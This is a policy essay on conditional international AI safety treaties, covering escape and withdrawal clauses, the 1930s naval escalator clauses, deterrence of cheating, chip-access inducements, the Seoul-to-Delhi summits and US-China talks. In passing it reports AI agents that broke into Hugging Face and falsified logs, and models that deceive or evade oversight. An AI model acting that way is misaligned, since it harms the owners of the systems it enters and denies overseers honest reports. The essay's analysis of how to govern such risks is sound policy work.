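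The best argument for an escape clause is that no government will sign without one. A leader who stopped a national project and then saw a rival outside the agreement take the lead would have given up an advantage for nothing, and few legislatures would ratify a treaty that allowed this to happen. Past practice supports this argument. All nine arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed give a party some way out, and several let it leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

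Even without the clause, states might not be bound. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may sometimes leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI could be such a change. But Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had argued about outsiders for months would struggle to claim that they had not foreseen one.

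Critics can answer that the clause releases everyone when restraint matters most. Outsiders are likely to be catching up just as models become dangerous, because any given capability gets cheaper to develop over time. Once one party resumes work, the others can treat it as a "comparably dangerous" developer and use the clause themselves.

A narrow clause would reduce this problem. An outsider's progress may be a reason to resume training, but it is no reason to publish a dangerous model's weights or let terrorists use the model. The clause should therefore release a state only from the duty to halt.

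### The naval escalator clauses

Governments have used escape clauses like this before. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan. Article 21 let any of the three exceed its limits if it judged that new warship construction by an outside power materially affected its security. That country had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases.

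In July 1936 Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its treaty limit. By early September the United States had said "very reluctantly" that it would do the same, and Japan had announced that it would keep surplus destroyers and submarines, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). None of the three countries broke the treaty. The U.S. State Department told a Japanese diplomat that it did not question Japan's right to be the "sole judge" of its own case.

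After Japan left the talks on a successor treaty, Britain, France and the United States signed the treaty in March 1936, agreeing to build no battleship larger than 35,000 tons. Article 25 allowed a party to depart from the limits if an outside power authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded them and the party's security required a response. Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances. In a memorandum, the American official Pierrepont Moffat explained that Article 26 applied only to the current year's building programme, while Article 25 would lift the limits on ship types for the rest of the treaty's term.

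By early 1938 these governments had received reports that Japan was building larger battleships, and Japan refused to give them any information. The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, wanted to use the escalator clause, but in a telegram of 8 March 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, he admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship over the limit. He argued that Japan's secrecy itself affected American security, which supported using Article 26.

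Later that month Hull agreed to use Article 25 if the other parties preferred it. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed justifying this by saying that Japan's refusal left them "no alternative" but to accept the reports. Britain's formal note gave much the same reason, according to the newspaper report *Navy Strength* (1938). Britain and the United States gave notice around 1 April, which began three months of consultation. France said it would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons, as *Naval Force* (1938) reported.

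Although Hull had told his diplomats that the United States wanted no upper limit and might act alone if the talks dragged on, the country accepted one. On 30 June 1938 the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the maximum gun calibre at 16 inches, as the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that day (Hansard, 1938). The protocol took effect immediately and Italy joined in December, according to the British government's record of the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). Germany signed a parallel protocol with Britain (*Britain, France, U.S.A.*, 1938).

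The reports about Japan were right. In November 1937 it had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The new limit was still far below that. War ended the treaty in September 1939, too soon to show how long the higher limit would have lasted.

This case gives some support to both sides of the argument. The clause kept three governments within a common limit after a rival had refused to join, and they consulted before raising the limit. But they raised it by nearly 30 percent on evidence that the American government had privately called unconvincing.

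An AI agreement could copy the procedure of 1938. A party that suspected an outsider would formally question it, consult the other parties for a fixed period, and then resume training only up to a new limit that applied to all parties. It would have to tell the other parties openly that its work was no longer safe, much as METR's wording requires a company to tell the authorities. The parties would halt training again if the outsider stopped.

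Two features of AI make this harder. A battleship took years to build, so three months of talks mattered little, but three months is a large part of a seven-month lead in AI. Silence is also weaker evidence, because companies and defence ministries routinely refuse to discuss unreleased models. If every refusal counted as proof, any party could use the clause whenever it liked.

### When cheating pays

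Parties may also be tempted to cheat. A simple game shows how good detection must be to deter cheating. Suppose two states each get 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. A state that breaks the agreement undetected gets 4. If the other state detects the breach, both race and each gets 1.

If the chance of detection is *p*, a breach is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p* on average, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. Breaching therefore has no average advantage once *p* is at least 1/3. If an undetected breach is worth 10 instead of 4, the average value of breaching is 10 − 9*p*, and *p* must be at least 7/9 to remove the advantage. For an undetected breach worth any *T* above 3, *p* must be at least (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1).

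| Prize for an undetected breach | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 (33%) |
| 6 | 3/5 (60%) |
| 10 | 7/9 (78%) |
| 20 | 17/19 (89%) |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure what such outcomes are worth to a government. But they show that an inspection system that is good enough when a treaty is signed may later become inadequate, even if it works as well as it did before.

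The prize may grow as the trigger nears because the last steps could bring the largest gains. Automated AI research could turn a short lead into a permanent one, and it would also give inspectors less time to discover a secret project. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of discovering a project each month, they have about a 34 percent chance of finding it within four months, which is enough to deter a breach when the prize is 4. When the prize is 10, the risk of discovery would deter a breach only if the project took at least 15 months. If AI helped the state finish in six months, the chance of discovery would be only 47 percent.

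A government that takes the danger seriously expects to gain less from breaching the agreement. If a successful breach would be worth 10, but the government sees an even chance of it ending in a disaster worth 0, the breach is worth 5 on average, and a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. Shared evidence about loss of control could therefore help sustain an agreement. The novice weapons tripwire is less of a problem because a government would gain almost nothing by crossing it.

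### Inducements to join

States would have fewer occasions to use an escape clause if fewer countries stayed outside the agreement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes using access to the most advanced chips as an incentive to join. His model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may not export nuclear material to states without safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, parties would not export large quantities of advanced AI chips to a state unless an international AI agency had found that it complied with agreed safeguards. A state that later complied could start buying again.

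Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records every transfer. Reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, could be enough to start.
2. A chain of custody makes the last registered holder responsible if a chip goes missing, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, which might include a way to confirm a chip's location or to disable it remotely.
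4. The parties withhold chips from any state that does not take part in the international agency.

The threat is effective because chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a country relying on old chips would soon fall behind. Few states would need to agree at first, since the critical suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks states with their own AI rules would want to join, to stop others from becoming "compute havens" that use weak regulation to attract developers, much as tax havens attract money.

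Belfield concedes that controls encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and methods that need less computing power. He adds that countries that import many chips but lack effective AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, may resent an arrangement that lets only some countries have advanced AI. The plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing, and he says the case for it would be much weaker otherwise. Small biological models are already an exception to that assumption.

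China is the hardest case. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, partly because of concerns about espionage and Chinese objections to export controls. He points out that his plan would at least give China a way to regain access to chips, which the American controls of 2024 did not. But an agreement that needs China as a founding party can't start by excluding it, and a government whose chip supply depends on a rival's approval has a strong reason to make its own chips.

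The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which wants a global halt to the development of superintelligence, proposes bringing both the United States and China into an agreement early. Other members would get technical help and access to shared computing for beneficial uses. Richer members would pay more of the monitoring costs, which are hardest on small economies. Outsiders would lose access to chips and manufacturing equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The ban is meant to protect companies inside the agreement from cheaper competitors that spend less on safety. Without that protection, companies might lobby their governments not to join.

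The MIRI Technical Governance Team also worries that researchers would move to countries outside the agreement, so its proposal would have members forbid their citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members would first impose sanctions, then use cyber operations, and finally seize or disable hardware. Seizing or disabling hardware could start a war, particularly with a nuclear power, and some governments might not join the agreement because they don't want to be asked to support such action.

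Suppose that members of the agreement in this game also receive chips and trade worth *b* as an inducement, and that a cheat keeps these benefits until it is caught. With a prize of 10, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 7/9 to 7/(9 + *b*). Benefits worth 2 lower it from 78 to 64 percent, but lowering it to 1/3 would take benefits worth 12, four times the value of mutual restraint. A trade deal is unlikely to be worth that much to a country close to the lead. A country with no leading developer should be much easier to persuade, because it has little chance of winning the prize and needs imported chips.

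### Loosening the limits and leaving

Parties also need to know when restraint will end. Finke calls a condition that loosens the limits once it is met a relaxation condition, and one that ends the agreement a termination condition. None of the treaties he surveyed contains specific criteria for ending it entirely. They mainly set out how a state may leave when the goal has not been met.

States have used these provisions with mixed results. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it, and announced it again in 2003, but many states do not recognise its departure. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, notice from any one state ended the agreement for everyone two years later, and Japan gave that notice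 in 1934. No state has ever used the exit from the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires only three months' notice.

Finke grades seven approaches to relaxation on four tests. He ranks accuracy first, meaning whether the approach tracks the real danger even when people try to manipulate it. The other three, in order, are how much sovereignty states keep, verifiability (whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met), and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

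| Approach | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium (low in his text) |
| No incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint project to develop AI worldwide | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
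| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in preparedness, which includes both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only approach rated highly for accuracy, but it is hard to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent some 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. Nobody succeeded on all ten questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits based on the first result would have done so too early.

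The incident approach has a different weakness, because anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last year preparing to race once it expired.

Finke bases his advice on a scenario in which an agreement caps the computing power used for training. NATO members and China have signed it, but some countries outside it could still develop advanced AI, though with much less capacity. No party can remotely shut down another's data centres, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also assumes that states fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect large economic gains from AI.

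In that scenario, he recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events.

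Finke derives the notice period from data-centre building times. He imagines an outsider that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one company finished a leading facility in about four. With a four-month notice period, a party that gave notice the day construction started would be free to resume just as the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

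The calculation has no margin for delay, so if the party discovered the construction two months late, the outsider would have a two-month start. Finke acknowledges that reliable monitoring of outsiders or faster construction would change the calculation. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team would require 12 months' notice, during which a departing state must help to neutralise its own large chip clusters. This would better protect the remaining members. But a government leaving because a rival was about to overtake it would be unlikely to spend that year disabling the equipment it needed to compete.

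An if-then commitment needs fewer conditions for relaxing it than a general cap on computing does, because the duty to halt ends when adequate safeguards are in place. Finke sees this as a possible advantage of limits based on capability, although he thinks nobody can yet define capabilities in a way that resists manipulation. States would still have to revise the compute threshold used to select models for testing, and decide what happens if they can't agree on a revision.

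His five-year plan favours whoever wants the limits to end, because continuing them requires agreement. A state that expected to win a race could block every proposed condition and wait for the limits to expire. The parties could instead keep the existing limits in force until they agreed on new ones, while each kept its right to withdraw. A government that wanted to race would then have to leave openly and give its reasons.

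## How governments and scholars received the idea

Governments have not negotiated terms this detailed. They came closest to agreeing on a shared trigger in May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain held in Seoul four months before Karnofsky's first Carnegie Endowment paper appeared. Sixteen AI companies made promises about thresholds on the first day, and ministers signed a statement about thresholds on the second.

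### The Seoul promises

The companies included most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu. The Effective Altruism Forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the commitments they signed. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. A threshold could be a capability, a risk estimate or something else, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached it.

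The companies also agreed that their thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If the United States and China ratified a common threshold, the signatory companies based in those countries would already have promised to align their own with it. But no international agreement contained a threshold for AI capabilities in 2024 or in late 2026. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons bind most governments, but they do not specify how capable an AI model may be at advising on such weapons.

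The post's author was partly impressed, but pointed out that the text did not settle where the thresholds should be or whether the safeguards would be sufficient. Few people were checking whether companies followed their existing policies. The author also regretted that the commitments did not cover internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of its models. That omission looks worse after OpenAI's 2026 incidents, which involved models the company was running internally.

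At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024), a regulatory news service.

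The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from the most advanced models "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define which capabilities of frontier models or systems could pose severe risks. They aimed to develop proposals for consideration before the Paris summit.

The ministers committed their governments to very little. They expressed an ambition to produce proposals but did not agree on what any government would do once a model crossed a threshold. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, went further in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, saying that countries would work together to "set" thresholds.

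The ministers named two dangers that governments could plausibly fear in common. One was a model that could meaningfully help "non-state actors" to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. This is close to Karnofsky's novice example and leaves out state programmes. The other was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. But when the ministers described their own role in managing risk, they referred to "commercially or publicly available" models in their jurisdictions, which would exclude a model that a defence ministry built for itself.

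### Paris and New Delhi

The official statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), held in Paris that February, contains none of the promised proposals, no threshold and no plan for setting one. Its signatories noted the voluntary commitments from Seoul, then addressed wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and open models. China signed it, along with 57 other countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

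The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit's statement. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the British government complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Transformer concluded that the summit had entirely ignored the promises made in Seoul. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the organisers did not schedule any follow-up from the companies, although their frameworks were due by then.

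Governments did not produce the shared thresholds, but some of the other Seoul work was completed. Scientists delivered the first full *International AI Safety Report*, though Transformer complained that the organisers had relegated it to a side event. More organisations had joined the company commitments by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies kept their promise in part. By March, METR had counted twelve with published frontier safety policies, though not all of them were among the original sixteen.

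The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further away from the idea. Its declaration was supported by 86 countries, including the United States and China, but contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported. The Indian government also announced voluntary "frontier AI commitments" with companies on sharing data about how people use AI and improving AI in under-represented languages. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, observed that these commitments did not overtly mention governments' earlier attempts to coordinate action on risk.

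Politics explains some of this. The American government had changed between Seoul and Paris, and both later hosts wanted to promote their own AI industries. But the ministers at Seoul had also set themselves a nine-month deadline without naming anyone to draft the proposals or saying what would happen if none arrived, so they faced no consequences for missing it.

### How far each government has gone

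A government can endorse thresholds that companies choose or write them into its own law, but neither step gives another state a right to complain if a model crosses a threshold and no one acts. By late November 2026, no government had publicly accepted a duty to another state to restrict or halt a model that reached a specified capability.

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The trigger is formally a capability, with compute as a stand-in. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, borrows heavily from company frameworks. A developer that signs it defines tiers of risk in terms of capabilities and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks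 acceptable, though the Commission can challenge that judgement.

The Act already resembles an agreement between states in that it binds 27 countries to the same rules and gives a common body power to enforce them. But its duties fall on companies that sell to the European market, so France has no duty to Germany to halt a French model that proves dangerous.

The Biden administration signed the Seoul statement, and California has since passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities but lets them choose the thresholds. The Trump administration has been hostile to international approaches. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, as Perrigo reported, but the United States endorsed the Delhi declaration the next day. Brookings' *Takeaways from the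 India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that the United States may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures. That position would rule out a treaty duty but allow shared tests.

China's official texts are more supportive of the general idea. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for risk-based testing, human control of AI, and talks at the United Nations on an international institution. It also objects to using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures against other countries, by which Beijing largely means American controls on chips. The initiative does not specify any capability that would oblige China to stop a model.

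Britain, which pressed hardest for thresholds in 2024, has passed no law of this kind and relies on AISI's tests instead. The United Nations cannot impose such a duty without its members' consent. In 2025 its General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. Both cover only non-military uses, and the panel is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls for the two bodies to propose safety frameworks and benchmarks that could bind, "or at least guide", national regulators.

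The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest to an exception, because it is a binding treaty between states. Each party must assess whether a moratorium or ban is needed for certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. However, each party makes that judgment itself and does not have to apply the convention to national security.

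| | Endorsed company thresholds? | Law built on them? | Duty owed to other states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, under Biden in 2024 | In some states, not federally | No; incident channel with China agreed in outline |
| China | No; one Chinese company signed at Seoul | No; security assessments cover public services | No; incident channel with the United States agreed in outline |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, through the AI Act and its code | No; common rules bind companies |
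| United Kingdom | Yes, as co-host at Seoul | No | No |
| United Nations | No common position | Not applicable | No |

### The US–China dialogue

The incident channel in the table grew out of talks between the United States and China that began badly. In 2023 the two governments discussed an emergency line for AI at a meeting near San Francisco, and the following year they sent delegations to Switzerland. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap.

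The two countries still reached one agreement that November, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. It restricted a particular use of AI regardless of what models could do. Sullivan said he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested.

It changed its mind because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments. By May 2026 their officials were quietly discussing an emergency channel again. The governments would not talk about the capability until it existed, which is a poor sign for anyone who hoped they would commit themselves in advance.

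The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration in September, as part of trade talks, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Including AI in trade talks could help because negotiators could trade chips for safeguards, but a dispute over tariffs could also end the dialogue.

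On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, uses "AI" when describing the same two measures. Neither side presented the deal as a limit on development. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

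A promise to warn a rival about an incident is a small if-then commitment between states, in which the incident triggers a duty to notify. But InfoCom noted in September that the governments had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution instead expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

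Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Without a federal law requiring this, an American official could not promise to pass on more than companies chose to disclose or state laws brought to light.

Chinese expectations for the next round were concrete. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the negotiations. They hoped to work first on a common grading of risks, including which model behaviours count as serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Behaviour that meets the definition of serious loss of control could later trigger stricter duties. Consequences for failing to report would make reporting an obligation between the two governments.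 The account also supported giving more countries a voice, in line with Beijing's general preference for wider forums.

On 10 November Bessent said the two sides were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, Sputnik reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen at the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

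The day after the summit closed, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He didn't say what they would contain or when they would come, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same briefing he said he wanted China to have only older chips and would accept it getting none. That position leaves little room for Belfield's plan to reward safeguards with access to chips.

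United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Agreeing on such duties would take the two governments beyond warning each other about accidents and much closer to the if-then commitments that companies make.

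### Agreement without a shared forecast

Supporters of if-then commitments value them mainly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. An article in Transformer made this case in autumn 2024, after a fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers write safety plans and follow them. Opponents had called for "evidence-based" policy and objected that nobody had seen AI cause a catastrophe. The article replied that a government should not wait to see one, and that a conditional rule is evidence-based because its restrictions begin only when signs of danger appear. If the dangerous capability never arrives, developers will only have had to plan and test.

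*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and other academics, proposed a blueprint that matches policy responses to possible conditions, such as a capability or a demonstrated harm. The group included people who doubted the more alarming forecasts, and their support suggests that the conditional form can attract sceptics as well as people who are worried about AI.

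Transformer was more cautious about enforcement. It argued that governments should force companies to write commitments and keep them, but should not dictate their content, because too little was known about which capabilities to look for and how to test for them. Two rival states could hardly copy this arrangement, because if each let its own companies choose the thresholds, neither would know what the other had promised.

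The argument from disagreement is also weaker for states than for the public within one country. Two governments don't need to share a forecast, but they must agree on which capability matters, how to test for it and who judges the result. They must also show a rival some of their evidence from the start, which may be a larger sacrifice than planning and testing are for a company. The supporters' best answer is that every other kind of agreement needs these things too, and most would also need the governments to agree on how soon the danger will come.

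### The case for limits now

Others think it is a mistake to wait for a sign of danger. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a treaty that would ban large training runs immediately, without waiting for a test result. They want the United States and China to stop the advance towards superintelligence until developers can continue safely. Some politicians want much the same. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote in November 2026 that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027.

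Timing is a large part of the case for this position. A trigger is useful only if the response can begin soon after it, and governments are slow. Transformer raised the concern that legislation begun after a model crossed a tripwire might take another 24 months. If the measure used for the buffer doubled every six months, it would grow sixteenfold in that time, and a sixfold buffer of the kind Anthropic once aimed for would run out after about fifteen and a half months. Building reliable means of verification would take years more, so a treaty negotiated after the warning could easily come too late. Tests can also fail to detect that a model has crossed the tripwire.

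The timing argument, however, is a stronger objection to a conditional agreement that governments put off than to one they make now. If they agreed now, they could pass the laws, register the chips and train the inspectors before any model met the trigger. A ban needs the same preparations, so its supporters and those of a conditional agreement could work together on them for some time. They would disagree once a leading developer wanted to begin a training run that the ban would forbid but that no test result had yet given grounds to stop.

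An immediate ban would also give up medical and economic benefits because of a forecast that many governments don't accept. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Support may grow quickly after a frightening event, and a finished draft would then be useful. But after Seoul, governments failed even to propose a threshold for severe risk, so they seem unlikely to agree to stop first.

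### Would earlier triggers already have fired?

Some people who want a pause argue that the logic of if-then commitments already requires one. They say a careful person writing such a commitment in 2020 would probably have chosen as a trigger an AI system that appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, so developers should act as if they had made that commitment and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the developers have put them in place. On this view, developers should pause even if a model only nearly met the condition, because they should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

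The events of 2026 make the argument harder to dismiss. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Almost anyone drafting a trigger on deception in 2020 would have wanted it to cover this kind of concealment.

The best reply is that people in 2020 knew too little to write a good trigger. Deception seemed like a sign of a powerful system with its own plans, but researchers later elicited it from models that could do little harm. People should be free to change a trigger when they learn that the sign it relies on is less reliable than they thought. The proposed pause also has no workable end, because safety researchers disagree about safeguards and a single group of dissenters could prolong it indefinitely.

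Even so, the reply creates a problem for anyone promoting a treaty. If experts chose the wrong signs in 2020, negotiators may choose the wrong ones now, and a government facing an expensive halt will say that they did. The retroactive argument does have a modest use in checking drafts. Before signing, each government could apply a proposed trigger to the models and incidents of the past few years and state whether it would have acted. If a government would have looked for an excuse, the others should learn this before they rely on it.

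### The soft-law alternative

Many scholars of international relations doubt that states will accept binding duties. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, argue that rivalry between states and the poor condition of existing international bodies hinder the creation of an ambitious new institution. They would instead strengthen the loose collection of bodies already working on AI. Klein and Patrick (2024), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, also expect overlapping institutions rather than a single one with authority over everything. Much of what such bodies produce is soft law, meaning standards, declarations and shared practices that guide states without legally binding them. Governments can revise these quickly, which suits a technology that changes every few months.

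Specialists on the US-China rivalry were hardly more optimistic in 2026. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it is reluctant to accept limits.

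The Seoul ministerial statement is the best evidence against relying on soft law alone. It was a non-binding promise on exactly this subject, and governments missed its deadline. Soft law did better where promises demanded little or where someone later made them compulsory. Companies published frameworks, safety institutes compared their methods, and European officials turned company practice into a code backed by a binding act. Governments could therefore use soft law to settle much of what counts as a trigger and how to test for it. But soft law is much less likely to stop a government from pursuing a training run that it believes will put it ahead.

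Binding agreements can also be more flexible than sceptics sometimes suggest. Finke surveyed treaties and found that they usually give parties a way out.

Another kind of scepticism concerns who needs to be involved. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that companies build the most advanced systems almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China, so nothing forces governments into a worldwide conversation. He may be right about worldwide talks, but the same concentration means that very few countries would need to sign an agreement for it to cover most of the models that matter, at least until other countries catch up.

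### The unanswered question in the TIME proposal

Barten's TIME article proposing a conditional AI safety treaty drew a blunt objection within minutes of his posting it on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader objected that an article should not announce a solution and leave safety institutes to work out its crucial details later, above all the point at which AI comes too close to escaping control. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) records the discussion.

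Barten changed the headline, which TIME had chosen, and accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that he wanted to outline a solution and that others would have to work out much of it, including when to pause. Treaties often leave technical limits to expert bodies, which would have been a better defence than the one he gave. But that approach works only when the experts have an accepted way to set the limits, and nobody had one for loss of control in 2024.

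Barten hoped that Trump's circle would take up the treaty because some of its members recognised the risks of AI. A second reader questioned this because he or she thought they were mainly worried that China would build advanced AI first, which is a reason to race. Barten replied that awareness of how powerful AI could become is often a first step towards concern about its dangers. Two years later, both could cite remarks Trump made within a single week. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, and on his return he announced guardrails with Xi.
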